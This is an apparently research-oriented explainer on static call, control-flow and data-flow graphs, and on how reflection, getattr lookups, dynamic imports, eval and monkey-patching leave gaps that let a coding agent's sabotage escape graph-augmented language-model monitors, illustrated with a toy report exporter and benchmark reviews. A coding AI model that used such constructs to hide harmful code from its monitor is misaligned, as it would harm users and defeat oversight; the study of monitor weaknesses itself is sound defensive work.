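# Code constructs that hide sabotage from static control-flow and data-flow graphs

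## What program graphs record and what they can leave out

Static program analysis works out what a program can do by reading its code, without running it. Optimising compilers have used it since the early 1960s, and bug finders and code editors took it up later (Møller and Schwartzbach, *Static Program Analysis*, 2025). Many of these tools first turn the code into a program graph, which is any graph extracted statically from code. The nodes stand for pieces of the program, and the edges stand for relations between them, such as "this function can call that one".

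Language models now use these graphs too. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, note that call graphs give models context about the code they work on. One such use is monitoring, in which a second model checks a coding agent's program for sabotage, meaning code meant to cause harm the user did not ask for while appearing to do the assigned task. The second model is a graph-augmented monitor if a program graph is part of its input or is used to filter that input.

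Such a monitor can miss any program behaviour that the graph does not show. Most of these gaps come from ordinary language features, such as a function name that the program computes while it runs. Building the graphs for a program small enough to check by eye helps show where the gaps arise.

### The report exporter

```python
 1  import json
 2
 3  def load_config(path):
 4      with open(path) as f:
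 5          return json.load(f)
 6
 7  def write_file(path, text):
 8      with open(path, "w") as f:
 9          f.write(text)
10
11  def delete_reports(folder):
12      print("would delete", folder)
13
14  def export_report(rows, config):
15      text = "\n".join(rows)
16      if config["title"]:
17          text = config["title"] + "\n" + text
18      write_file(config["out"], text)
19
20  def main():
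21      config = load_config("report.json")
22      export_report(["north,14", "south,9"], config)
23
24  main()
```

The program reads its settings from a file, joins some rows of text and writes them out. The function `delete_reports` belongs to a clean-up job elsewhere, and here it only prints a line. The monitor has to determine whether `export_report` can reach `delete_reports`. A reader can easily see that it cannot in this short program, but a program with thousands of functions is too large to check by eye, so the monitor needs a graph.

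A control-flow graph has statements or blocks as nodes, with an edge wherever one can execute directly after another. In `export_report`, line 15 leads to the test on line 16, which leads to line 17 if true and directly to line 18 if false. Python also adds paths that are barely visible in the source. If `f.write` fails on line 9, control jumps to hidden clean-up code that closes the file. *CPyGraph* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes a tool that reads Python's compiled bytecode instead of its source, partly because such jumps are explicit there.

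The data-flow graph records where values go, which the order of statements does not show. It links each place a value is set to the places where it may be used. Tools usually compute it by walking the control-flow graph. An assignment reaches a later use if some path connects the two with no new assignment to the same variable in between. The `text` from line 15 reaches line 17 and, along the false exit, line 18. The `text` from line 17 also reaches line 18. Line 18 therefore has two incoming edges for one variable, and the graph does not show which one applies on a given run.

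Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren (1987), in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, wanted a form of the program free of accidental ordering, so that compilers could rearrange it. Their program dependence graph keeps the data-flow edges and replaces plain succession with control dependence, which ties a statement to the test that decides whether it runs. The definition goes through a notion called post-domination: node W post-dominates node V if every path from V to the end of the function passes through W. Then Y is control dependent on X when two conditions hold:

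- some path leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node in between, and
- Y does not post-dominate X.

Line 17 meets both conditions for the test on line 16. Line 18 fails the second because it runs whether the test is true or false.

| Graph | Edges inside `export_report`, by line number |
|---|---|
| Control-flow | 14→15, 15→16, 16→17 (true), 16→18 (false), 17→18 |
| Data-flow | `rows`: 14→15; `config`: 14→16, 14→17, 14→18; `text`: 15→17, 15→18, 17→18 |
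| Program dependence | all the data-flow edges, plus the control dependence 16→17 (true) |

The monitor's question is about functions, though, so answering it requires the call graph, which has functions as nodes and an edge from each caller to each function it may call. Without Python's own library functions, the exporter's call graph has three edges: `main` to `load_config`, `main` to `export_report`, and `export_report` to `write_file`. The node `delete_reports` has no incoming edge. A search that follows edges from `export_report` until it finds nothing new reaches only `write_file`, so the monitor's answer is no.

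Drawing those three edges was easy because each call names its target. Python also lets a program store a function in a variable, pass it as an argument or return it from another function, and then the name at the call doesn't identify the target. The call-graph tool PyCG (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) handles this in two steps. It first builds an assignment graph, which records what each name may refer to. Then it goes through the calls, looks up every function the called name may refer to, and adds an edge for each. If line 18 were `writer(config["out"], text)` and the line before it were `writer = write_file`, PyCG would still find the edge. Chen and Li interleave the two steps. Each newly resolved call brings the body of another function into the analysis, the values inside that body may resolve further calls, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

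The last graph combines the control-flow graph, the program dependence graph and the syntax tree (the nesting of expressions inside statements). All three have a node for every statement, so Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014) joined them at those nodes in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*. *Code Property Graph*, a documentation page for Joern, an open-source tool built on the idea, defines the result as a directed, edge-labelled, attributed multigraph. This means that every edge has a direction and a label, every node carries properties such as a name or a type, and two nodes may have several edges between them.

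The merger lets one query search all three structures. LLVM Project's *LLVM meets Code Property Graphs* gives a short Joern query that checks whether the result of one call can flow into the argument of another. Run on the exporter, the same query should find a flow from `load_config` to `write_file`, since the settings include the output path. Yamaguchi and colleagues built such a graph for the Linux kernel, with 52 million nodes and 87 million edges, and used it to find 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They linked functions by the calls visible in the source, so a call that isn't visible there gets no link.

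### Sound graphs and exact ones

How much the "no" for `delete_reports` is worth depends on the graph behind it. An analysis is sound if its graph includes everything that can happen in any execution. When a sound graph has no path between two functions, the program cannot get from one to the other. A path that does exist means only "perhaps", because a sound graph may contain edges that no run ever takes. (The word can mislead. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call a testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, however many it misses, which is close to the reverse.)

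Soundness is all or nothing, so comparisons between tools use two proportions. Write S for the edges of the static graph, D for the calls in a dynamic call graph (the calls recorded while the program runs), and R for all the calls that some execution could make. Then

graph recall = |S ∩ D| / |D|

graph precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|

Graph recall is the share of the calls seen at run time that the static graph contains, and graph precision is the share of the static graph's edges that are real. For the exporter, both are 100%. If `export_report` also called `delete_reports` through a construct that the tool skips, a run would show four calls and the graph would still have three, so recall would be 75% and precision 100%. The missing call would be the only one the monitor needs to catch sabotage. Recall counts every edge equally, so a high average doesn't show that the graph contains the calls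 that matter to a monitor.

Both proportions are hard to measure because nobody has the full set R for a large program. Researchers often substitute the calls they saw while running tests. Real edges that the tests never exercised then count as false, so *NoCFG* (2021), a paper on fast call-graph construction, marks its precision figures as a lower bound. Salis and colleagues instead compare PyCG with graphs they drew by hand, and report about 99.2% precision and 69.9% recall.

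Perfect recall is easy to achieve on its own. *NoCFG* points out that a graph linking every function to every other is already sound. For the exporter's five functions, that graph has 20 edges, of which three are real, and it shows only that any function might reach any other.

No tool can get every edge exactly right for every program and always finish. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which Møller and Schwartzbach put informally as saying that all interesting questions about the input and output behaviour of programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly in every case. In the exporter example, an exact tool for the monitor's question could also be used to determine whether any given program P ever stops. Someone would only have to add two lines to the end of `export_report`, one that runs P until it stops and one that then calls `delete_reports`. `export_report`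 would then reach `delete_reports` if and only if P stops. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every P.

P can also be a simple program. One example starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches one. Computers have checked that all starting values up to 2^68 reach one, but there is still no proof that every number does. If that loop comes before a line of code, whether the line always runs is an open problem in mathematics. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that no analysis can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to handle programs that always stop.

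Rice's theorem rules out an exact graph, but not a conservative one that includes every possible edge. For the two added lines, a tool can draw the edge to `delete_reports` even though the edge is spurious for some P. Ferrante and colleagues noted in a footnote that no algorithm can find the exact conditions under which a statement runs, but a conservative one can find all the possible conditions. The theorem therefore explains why graphs contain spurious edges, but it does not explain why real ones are missing.

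### Why tools skip features on purpose

In their manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not make unsound choices on purpose. They said a typical tool has a sound core, which covers all the possible behaviours of common language features, but treats a handful of other features as if they did almost nothing. For example, a tool may assume that `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, has no effect unless the text is clear from the source code. They called such analyses "soundy".

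Tools leave out such edges to keep the analysis precise and fast. Smaragdakis, one of the ten, discusses Java's `Class.forName` in his lecture slides. This call fetches a class by a name supplied as text. When the tool cannot tell what the text will be, he considers it too imprecise to assume every class in the program. In the exporter, one call through a computed name would need edges from `export_report` to all five functions, including `delete_reports`. A monitor would have to treat every harmless program that contains such a call as possibly harmful. The extra edges also slow the analysis, because each one gives the tool more values to follow.

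PyCG is soundy in this sense, and Salis and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. The tool skips code that a program generates with `eval` and ignores the effects of `getattr` and `setattr`, the Python functions that read and write an attribute by name. When a program calls into a module whose source is not available, PyCG draws an edge to the called function but none beyond it. Five years later, Chen and Li report similar limits for their own tool, which can leave generated code, unrestricted reflection, imports with computed names and native libraries unresolved. Even a proof of soundness may cover less than it seems to. *NoCFG* contains one, but the tool's recall on real projects was still below 100% because it did not support reflection.

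Livshits and colleagues argued that skipping some language features is acceptable for many uses, including security analysis. That seems right for accidental bugs, because a tool that finds most of them is still useful and the programmer did not choose the skipped features with the tool in mind. The argument is weaker for a monitor whose subject may be hostile. In that case, it matters much more that authors state what their tools leave out and measure the effect, as Livshits and colleagues also demanded.

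Analysis tools often give no warning when they leave an edge out of the graph. Rafieian and colleagues ran OPAL, a Java analysis framework, on a 13-line program that stores a class name in a variable, fetches the class with `Class.forName` and calls a method on it. OPAL left out the edge to that method without warning, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the method is unreachable. Chen and Li's tool instead attaches a record to each unresolved call (a call whose target the analysis could not determine), so a client can read "no path" as "no path among the calls the tool resolved".

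### Five kinds of gap

The features that tools skip do not all damage a graph in the same way. It is useful to have names for the differences:

- A *missing edge* comes from reflection, where the program picks a function by a name it computes while running: `export_report` and `delete_reports` both have nodes, and nothing joins them.
- A *missing node* comes from `eval`, or from a dynamic import of a module the tool never read, because the function that runs is not in the analysed source at all.
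- An *outdated edge* comes from monkey-patching, the replacement of a function while the program runs: the graph still links `export_report` to the `write_file` of line 7 after another function has taken over that name.
- A *branch whose condition is unknown* comes from a test on the environment, such as the date or the name of the machine, which the source code cannot settle.
- A *flow that leaves the graph* comes from a channel between processes, such as a file or a network connection, with one program writing and another reading.

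If an edge or a node is missing, the monitor's search from `export_report` ends too early and returns a false "no". An outdated edge is worse in one respect, because it leads to a specific but wrong target, often with no edge to the right one. Mild versions of this are common. *PyCG* ignores the order of statements, so if a variable holds first one function and then another, it keeps an edge to each, including the one the program no longer uses. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) identifies ignoring the order as the major reason PyCG is less precise than a rival tool that respects it.

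An unknown condition is a gap only in a loose sense, because the graph may still contain every edge. PyCG keeps both sides of every `if` by design, but the graph doesn't record when the program takes each side. An edge that the program follows only on one machine in one week looks the same as one it follows on every run. When a flow leaves the graph, the analysis may even be correct for the program it covers, because the deletion happens in a different program, for which the monitor has no graph.

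The exporter already has two of the five. The test on line 16 depends on the contents of `report.json`, which no tool can determine from the source code, and line 9 writes text to a file that any other program might read.

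## How a language-model monitor uses a graph

A program graph can reach a language-model monitor in three ways. It can replace the source code, so that the model reads a written form of the graph and nothing else. It can accompany the source. Or a separate program can use the graph to select which parts of the code the model reads. A missing edge does different damage in each case, and a small change to the report exporter makes this easy to follow. Suppose `export_report` ends with two more lines:

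```python
    action = "delete"
    globals()[action + "_reports"](config["out"])
```

`globals()` returns a dictionary of everything the file defines at its top level. The last line looks up `delete_reports` there by name and calls it. A person reading the two lines can work this out in seconds. A call-graph tool that doesn't compute the string in the brackets draws the same edges between the exporter's functions as before and no edge to `delete_reports`.

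### When the graph replaces the source

A monitor that receives only this call graph will answer that `export_report` cannot reach `delete_reports`. That answer follows from the input, and a more capable model would give it too, because nothing in the prompt points to the extra call.

Graph nodes often carry code as labels, so some of the source survives. *Representation Matters* (Stoltman, Tang and Cai, 2026) tests a format of this kind with RepBench, a benchmark that gives one model the same functions in ten forms. It contains 107 C and C++ functions from 30 projects, of which 55 have a known vulnerability and 52 are repaired versions. They cover five classes of memory and arithmetic bug: 56 functions concern integer overflow, 23 double free (releasing the same memory twice), 22 use after free (using memory already released), four heap overflow and two integer underflow. The prompt names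 the class to look for, and the model, qwen3.6-plus, answers "vulnerable" or "safe".

Joern parses the whole source file and exports the graphs of the function under test. To make the graphs readable for the model, a converter writes a row for each node with its line number, type and code, and adds up to 15 summaries of dependencies between nodes. The row for the last line of the altered `export_report` would contain the lookup, so a model that checks that row carefully could detect the call even though no edge represents it. The output would still not show what `delete_reports` does, because the export covers only one function.

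| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree and program dependence graph | 83.2% |
| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | 80.4% |
| Control-flow graph and program dependence graph | 73.8% |
| Source and all three graphs | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree | 72.1% |
| Source and syntax tree | 69.3% |
| Program dependence graph | 69.0% |
| Control-flow graph | 68.0% |
| Source and program dependence graph | 65.7% |
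| Source | 53.5% |

Source alone did barely better than a rule that calls every function vulnerable, which would score 51.4% on this set. The six graph-only forms together reached 74.4%, and the three forms with both source and graphs reached 69.4%. These figures exclude unusable answers. If those count as errors, the best form scores 78.5% and source alone 50.5%. Each form had only about 100 answers, with one attempt at each, so the order of the top two could easily be chance, but a gap of 30 points could not. Across all ten forms, the model recognised 76.1% of the safe functions but only 66.0% of the vulnerable ones, which matter most to a monitor, even though the prompt had named the kind of bug to look for.

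Stoltman and colleagues attribute the advantage of graph-only prompts to two causes. First, the syntax tree gives the exact operation on each line and the dependence graph shows which values and tests affect it, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct those links. Second, additional source text distracts the model, an effect they call context dilution. Their example is a repaired function from FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. The function checks that a number is small enough before it allocates memory for that many items. The model judged it correctly from all six graph-only prompts and wrongly from all four prompts that contained source. In the three prompts with both source and graphs, it picked out a size calculation in a different function of the same file. None of those three prompts was near the length limit.

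The example also suggests that the graph-only format may have helped simply by leaving out code. The source prompts included code from around the function under test, while the graph-only prompts covered just that function. Source prompts averaged 34,666 characters and graph-only prompts 16,858. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of showing dependencies from the benefit of leaving out the rest of the file.

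The software also shortened any prompt over 50,000 characters, first by removing worked examples and then by cutting the text. This affected 43.9% of the source prompts and 59.9% of the combined ones, but only 10.7% of the graph-only prompts. Stoltman and colleagues acknowledge that losing examples may have hurt performance with the combined prompts, independently of any distraction.

A cleaner comparison would give the model only the source code of the target function. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*. They trained three small language models on isolated C and C++ functions, so source and graph covered the same code. Source did best, with an F1 score of 73% against 71% for the best syntax tree. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions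 caught. The result does not refute RepBench, because a large model that only receives a prompt may behave differently from small models trained for the task, but it casts doubt on whether graphs are the better input in general.

Grasso and colleagues also removed the names, values and code snippets from Joern's syntax trees, keeping only the node types and the links between nodes. The F1 score fell to 67%, so some of what a model learns from a "graph" comes from the program text in its labels. Stoltman and colleagues tried a richer dependence graph, with tags for likely causes of bugs, and the model got only 57.9% of 19 functions right. The test set was different and very small, but they suspect the format was hard for the model to read because it came from the compiler's internal code rather than the C source.

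The 83.2% also applies only to functions whose graphs Joern could extract. Stoltman and colleagues removed every case in which parsing or extraction produced an empty or invalid graph, and they note that this may bias the result if the removed functions differ from the rest. A monitor can't exclude code this way. If it reads only graphs, it can't judge code when extraction fails, and its operators must decide whether such code passes. The filter would also have kept a graph that lacked a single edge, because such a graph is still well formed.

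### When the graph accompanies the source

When the monitor of the exporter gets both the code and the graph, it has enough information to answer correctly, because it can read the two new lines and the body of `delete_reports`. But the graph is missing an edge, which can mislead the model. The model can still work out the lookup if it uses the graph as a reading aid. If it assumes the graph lists every call, it may answer "no" despite the contrary evidence in the same prompt.

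In RepBench, prompts that combined the source with a graph scored 16 points higher than source-only prompts but five points lower than graph-only prompts. The five-point deficit comes mainly from integer overflow, where graph-only prompts scored 77.8% and combined prompts 65.8%. Combined prompts did better on double frees, with 76.2% against 64.6%, and the two were almost level on use after free. More than half of the functions concern integer overflow, so a test set with a different mixture of bugs could have produced a different overall ranking. Stoltman and colleagues tentatively suggest that the source helps the model follow the order in which a function releases memory.

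*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is built around combining source code with information from graphs. It parses a function into a syntax tree, a control-flow graph and a data-flow graph, removes nodes that seem unimportant, and follows a limited number of paths. It then uses fixed templates to describe what it found in short phrases. The prompt contains the source, these phrases, entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a summary of the function that the model wrote beforehand.

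The test set consisted of 435 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model can't succeed by recognising the general look of risky code. With GPT-4o, VulTriage judged both functions correctly in 147 pairs, compared with 81 for the best competing method. VulTriage classified 63.56% of individual functions correctly, but it flagged 54% of the repaired ones as vulnerable. To measure what the graphs contributed, Tang and colleagues removed the graph descriptions and repeated the test on 131 pairs. The number of pairs with both functions judged correctly fell from 55 to 42.

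This is better evidence than RepBench that a graph can help a model that already has the source. The benefit may also be clearer here because the prompts contain one function without the surrounding file, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that the cause is hard to identify.

The descriptions can lose information that the graph contained. Tang and colleagues illustrate their templates with a C function, `copy_bytes`, that takes a destination, a source and a length and passes all three to the call that copies the memory. The finished description traces only the length, and its list of parameters omits the destination. It includes a count of the data-flow edges retained, three of four, but that count covers only edges in the original graph, so an edge that the parser never found would not lower it. For the exporter, a line that lists the calls in `export_report` could name `write_file`,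 omit a call with an unknown target and still look complete, because none of the templates provides for such a call.

Another way to use both inputs is to give each to a separate model. Grasso and colleagues did this with models trained on source, syntax trees and control-flow graphs. Each model classified each function independently, and logical rules and majority votes combined the results. The F1 score rose from 73% for the best single model to 78%, because the models did not all fail on the same functions. A gap in a graph could not affect the model that reads only source, but two models that read graphs could outvote it under a plain majority vote.

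### When the graph selects what the model reads

Large programs often do not fit into a prompt or are very expensive to include, so there is a strong practical reason to use a graph to select the relevant code. The simplest filter starts from the function under review, follows the call edges and passes on every function it reaches. For the altered exporter, it would pass on `export_report` and `write_file` but omit `delete_reports`, because the graph has no edge to it. The prompt would still contain the lookup, so the model might guess from the name what `delete_reports` does, but it could not read the function. If `delete_reports` called ten other functions that nothing else used, the prompt would omit those too, so one missing edge can hide a large part of the program from the monitor.

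GMLLM, a detector of malicious Python packages, uses a more elaborate filter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline with five steps:

1. The software parses every Python file in a package and creates a node for each module, class and function, with its source code attached. Call edges link callers to the functions they call. Other edges link a module or class to what it defines, a class to its parent classes, and a decorator to the function it wraps. One special edge marks custom code that runs when a user installs the package.
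2. A language model writes rules for sensitive behaviour. Each rule is a short test on names, for instance whether a name begins with `socket.` or `requests.`, which would indicate network use. The software records for every node which rules it matches.
3. A graph neural network classifies the package as malicious or benign. It has two layers, and each layer mixes the values of a node with those of its neighbours, so information travels at most two edges. The network then averages over all nodes. It learns from labels for whole packages, so nobody has to mark the harmful lines.
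4. An explanation step finds the edges that contributed most to the verdict "malicious" and keeps the top 20.
5. A language model receives these edges and the nodes they connect, and gives a verdict with reasons.

The explanation step determines what the model gets to read. It assigns each pair of nodes a weight between zero and one and multiplies the weights by the graph:

Â = A ⊙ M

A is the table of edges, with a one for every edge in the graph and a zero for every other pair of nodes. M is the table of weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The software feeds the result Â back into the neural network and adjusts M, together with a similar set of weights on the nodes, to minimise

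−log p + λ₁ · (sum of the weights) + λ₂ · (uncertainty of the edge weights)

where p is the probability the network gives to "malicious", and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. The first term rewards edges that support the verdict, the second keeps their number small, and the third pushes the edge weights towards zero or one. If the graph lacks an edge, its entry in A is zero, and the product stays zero whatever the weight. The selection can discard edges from the graph, but it can't restore one that the parser missed.

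Gao and colleagues tested the pipeline on a collection of packages that includes 1,659 malicious ones from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They trained on 80% of the packages and tested on the rest. GPT-4o alone classified 90.39% correctly, and GMLLM with GPT-4o classified 95.62% correctly. Most of the benefit came from packages over 10 kilobytes, where the share of malicious packages caught rose from 67.25% to 87.20%. For packages between 5 and 10 kilobytes, that share fell slightly, from 98.30% to 97.45%. The pipeline also helped a newer model, Qwen3.5-Flash, raising the share of large malicious packages it caught from 80% to 93% on a subset of 600 packages.

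The filter greatly reduces the amount of text the model has to read. Qwen3.5-Flash needed about 320,000 tokens (word fragments) for an average large package without the pipeline and 639 with it. In a test with GPT-4o, raising the limit from 20 edges to 50 did not improve accuracy. For the packages in this collection, a tiny extract was usually enough to recognise malware.

| Version tested with GPT-4o | Accuracy |
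|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a graph | 90.39% |
| GMLLM without behaviour rules | 88.65% |
| GMLLM with general rules only | 91.86% |
| Graph neural network without GPT-4o | 92.22% |
| Full GMLLM | 95.62% |

Gao and colleagues take the 88.65% as a sign that the graph's structure is informative in itself, but it is lower than GPT-4o's score without any graph. The structure locates suspicious code well enough that the model can skip most of the package, but the pipeline needs the rules to improve on a model that reads everything. Those rules test names, which works well on ordinary malware. Several of the packages they show contain functions with names such as `steal_cookies`, but an agent that pretends to do its assigned task would be unlikely to use such a name.

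According to the paper's appendix, GMLLM builds call edges by visiting each call in the syntax tree and identifying its target from the imports, aliases and current scope. This description does not mention names that a program assembles as it runs, so the lookup in `export_report` would probably produce no edge to `delete_reports`.

`delete_reports` would still have some connections. It has a definition edge from its module, and probably a call edge to `print`, since the extracts from other packages include calls to library functions. These edges would presumably allow a function with no visible caller to be selected, but this is unconfirmed. Gao and colleagues write that they rank "call-graph edges", which would exclude definition edges, but the sample extract in their paper includes edges that look like definitions. The question hardly matters in a program as small as the exporter, because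 all its edges would fit within the limit of 20. In a package with thousands of functions, `delete_reports` would have to be selected on the basis of its own name and calls. The network could not connect the deletion with the export that triggers it.

The paper is also unclear about how much of a selected function the language model receives. In the main text, the extract includes each node's code, but the prompt in the appendix tells the model that it has only names and call relationships. If the prompt is accurate, GMLLM combines selection with replacement, so the model could not find the lookup even when the filter selects `export_report`.

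LLMxCPG (Lekssays et al., 2025) also belongs to this group. Stoltman and colleagues call it the work closest to their own and say it uses a code property graph to guide how it extracts context for a language model. The context any such method extracts depends on which edges it follows in the graph.

### Cases outside the tests

RepBench, VulTriage and the models of Grasso and colleagues judge one function at a time. They can show whether a graph helps a model find a flaw inside `export_report`, but the monitor has to determine whether `export_report` can reach another function. Of the systems tested here, only GMLLM works on whole packages with calls between files.

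The examples also differ from sabotage by a coding agent. The vulnerabilities in RepBench and VulTriage are mostly accidental. The packages in the GMLLM tests are real malware, and some of their authors probably tried to evade scanners, but they wrote their code before this pipeline existed. Gao and colleagues warn that attackers could study the system's explanations and write malware that it is less likely to detect, but they do not test any such malware. The people who wrote the code in these tests had no reason to exploit the gaps in a graph, so accuracy on it cannot show whether a capable saboteur would.

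False alarms are also a concern, because harmless code is much more common in practice than in these test sets. GMLLM with GPT-4o cleared 95.89% of benign packages. If one package in a thousand were malicious, it would raise about 41 false alarms for each correct detection. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which package repository administrators asked for a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

Researchers could test the effect of missing edges directly by taking programs that a monitor judges correctly, deleting one relevant edge from each program's graph while leaving the code unchanged, and counting how many verdicts change. Repeating this for each of the three designs would show how far a model with access to the source can compensate for an incomplete graph. The papers on RepBench, VulTriage and GMLLM report no such experiment.

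## Call targets chosen at run time through reflection and dynamic imports

Many ordinary programs use text to choose which function runs next. An editor reads plugin names from a settings file when it starts and loads those plugins. A serialiser rebuilding an object from stored data reads a class name in the data and creates an object of that class. A test framework searches a project for functions whose names begin with `test` and calls each one. All three rely on reflection, which lets a running program look up its own functions and classes by name. The editor also needs dynamic import, which loads a module whose name the program works out while it runs.

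A monitor can't treat reflection as a sign of sabotage, because ordinary programs often use it. *Judge* (Reif, Kübler and colleagues, 2019) found that modern Java programs frequently use the features that make call graphs incomplete. A tool's ability to find the target of a reflective call depends on how it finds call targets in general.

### How PyCG finds a target

In this version of the exporter, no line calls `write_file` by name:

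```python
def choose():
    return write_file

def run(handler, config, text):
    handler(config["out"], text)

def export_report(rows, config):
    text = "\n".join(rows)
    run(choose(), config, text)
```

PyCG still finds the call. As Salis and colleagues describe it, the tool keeps a set π(x) for every name x, containing everything that x may refer to. It treats `text` in `run` and `text` in `export_report` as different names. Four kinds of code add to the sets:

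- An assignment `x = y` adds y to π(x).
- A `return y` adds y to the set of an invented variable, `ret`, which stands for the function's result.
- A call adds each argument to the set of the matching parameter.
- An import adds the imported function or class to the set of its local name.

PyCG goes through the program repeatedly until the sets stop changing. On the first pass, it records that the `ret` of `choose` may be `write_file`. In `run`, it finds a call to `handler`, whose set is still empty. Then, in `export_report`, it adds the `ret` of `choose` to the set of `handler`. On the second pass, PyCG can follow the call in `run` from `handler` to `ret` and from `ret` to `write_file`, so it can connect the parameters of `write_file` to their arguments. The third pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops. It always stops because the sets only grow and a program has a finite number of names.

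PyCG then goes through the calls one last time. For each one, it follows the sets from the called name as far as they lead and draws an edge to every function it finds. The call to `handler` produces an edge from `run` to `write_file`.

PyCG only adds to a name's set of possible targets, so a name keeps its old targets after it is reassigned. *JARVIS* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from bpytop, a program that displays processor and memory use. bpytop stores different classes in a shared attribute at different times and calls `redo` on whichever class is there. In one function, only one class's `redo` can run, but PyCG draws edges to the `redo` methods of three classes.

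Repeated passes can also take too much time or memory on large programs. PyCG takes about 0.38 seconds per thousand lines on small packages, but when Huang and colleagues also ran it on six applications together with all their libraries, between 108,000 and 515,000 lines each, none of the runs finished. Four exceeded the 24-hour limit, one ran out of memory and one stopped with a recursion error.

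### Where the search stops

Now suppose that the original `export_report` ends by running a follow-up function whose name is in the settings file:

```python
    handler = getattr(sys.modules[__name__], config["handler"])
    handler(config["out"])
```

`sys.modules[__name__]` is the module that contains this code, and `getattr` fetches one of its attributes by name. If `report.json` contains `"handler": "delete_reports"`, the second line calls `delete_reports`.

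PyCG does not model what `getattr` does, so its search from `handler` ends immediately without finding a function, and the call graph has no edge from `export_report` to `delete_reports`. PyCG also fails to connect the parameter `folder` to `config["out"]`. This causes no other missing edges in this program, but if the argument were a function that the handler calls, PyCG would miss that call too.

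Even without the settings file, PyCG should leave the edge to `delete_reports` out of its call graph if the code contains `getattr(sys.modules[__name__], "delete_reports")`, because it ignores the effects of `getattr`. It handles dictionary lookups better, though a human reader would find both kinds of lookup equally clear. If `HANDLERS` is a dictionary of functions, PyCG treats `HANDLERS["delete"]` as an attribute called `delete` and can usually resolve the call.

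A dynamic import can remove more of the program. Suppose `delete_reports` moves to a separate file, `cleanup.py`, where a function called `run` calls it, and the exporter loads that file as a plugin:

```python
    plugin = importlib.import_module(config["plugin"])
    plugin.run(config["out"])
```

PyCG itself uses Python's `importlib` to locate each file that a program imports, and it records the location without running the file's code. This requires a module name, which an ordinary import statement provides. Salis and colleagues' import rule covers only such statements, so PyCG presumably never opens `cleanup.py`. The graph then lacks the nodes for `run` and `delete_reports` and the edge that leads to them. If the analyst gives PyCG `cleanup.py` separately, the graph includes the nodes but still lacks the edge from `export_report`.

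Salis and colleagues tested PyCG on 112 small programs in 16 categories, and it produced a sound call graph for 103 of them. None of the categories is specifically about reflection or dynamic imports, so the result provides little evidence of how well PyCG handles either.

### A class name in a Java variable

Java tools try harder to resolve reflection, but they can fail on very simple code. The program on which Rafieian and colleagues saw OPAL lose an edge comes down to four lines:

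```java
String name = "Target";
Class<?> c = Class.forName(name);
Object o = c.newInstance();
((Target) o).hello();
```

Rafieian and colleagues traced the missing edge to a short function in OPAL's source code:

1. At `Class.forName`, OPAL looks at the expression that supplies the name. The function accepts a string constant and returns "none" for everything else. The argument here is a variable, so OPAL gets no name.
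2. Without a name, OPAL doesn't know which class `c` stands for, so it can't tell what kind of object `newInstance` creates.
3. At the last line, OPAL needs to know which objects `o` may hold in order to choose the right version of `hello`. It knows of none, so it draws no edge to `Target.hello`.

The call with the missing edge is two lines below the code that causes the problem. It looks like an ordinary method call with the class name written next to it, and nothing on that line suggests that the target is hard to find. An analyst who compares the graph with a recorded run might blame `newInstance`, but that is also the wrong line.

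A tool could also avoid this failure by following the variable's only assignment, on the line before its use, to get the name. The cast in the last line succeeds only if the object belongs to `Target` or one of its subclasses, so a cruder algorithm that uses only the object's declared type should find the edge.

Reflective calls in real code are often hard to resolve. For example, one missed call-graph edge involved `FastCharsetProvider.java`, a file in Java's own library for character encodings. The code looks up a class name in a map and passes the result to `Class.forName`, so a tool has to know what the map contains to resolve the call.

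Published figures differ on how well OPAL handles reflection. Rafieian and colleagues, citing Reif and colleagues, write that OPAL resolves only 6 of 16 reflection tests, which are small hand-written programs that each exercise one way of using reflection. In *Unimocg* (2024), Helm, Roth and colleagues, who work on OPAL, ran a newer version of the same suite. Most of OPAL's algorithms scored 10 of 16, and the most precise one they tested scored 13. The best score for WALA, another Java framework, was 6. The lower figure for OPAL may be out of date, so 10 to 13 is the better estimate, but it doesn't show what share of reflective calls OPAL resolves in practice.

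The most precise algorithm gained its three extra tests because it tracks where the program created each object, even in a different function. Analyzing reflection often requires this, since one function may look up a method and another may call it.

### Working out the name

String analysis tries to determine what text a variable can hold. According to *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017), it is the mainstream way to resolve reflective calls, and Soot, WALA and other Java tools use it. How much work it takes depends on where the name comes from. For the exporter, the possibilities range from trivial to impossible:

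| Name passed to `getattr` | What the analysis has to do |
|---|---|
| `"delete_reports"` | read the constant |
| `name`, after `name = "delete_reports"` | follow one assignment |
| `action + "_reports"` | find every value of `action` and join the texts |
| `names[action]` | find what the program has stored in `names` |
| `config["handler"]` | know the contents of `report.json` |

The name in the first row is constant, and many tools can resolve it. The names in the other rows are computed in a broad sense, although the second and third may need only a little more analysis. Tools fail on different rows. PyCG fails on all of them because it ignores `getattr`, while Rafieian and colleagues found that OPAL's check failed on the Java equivalent of the second.

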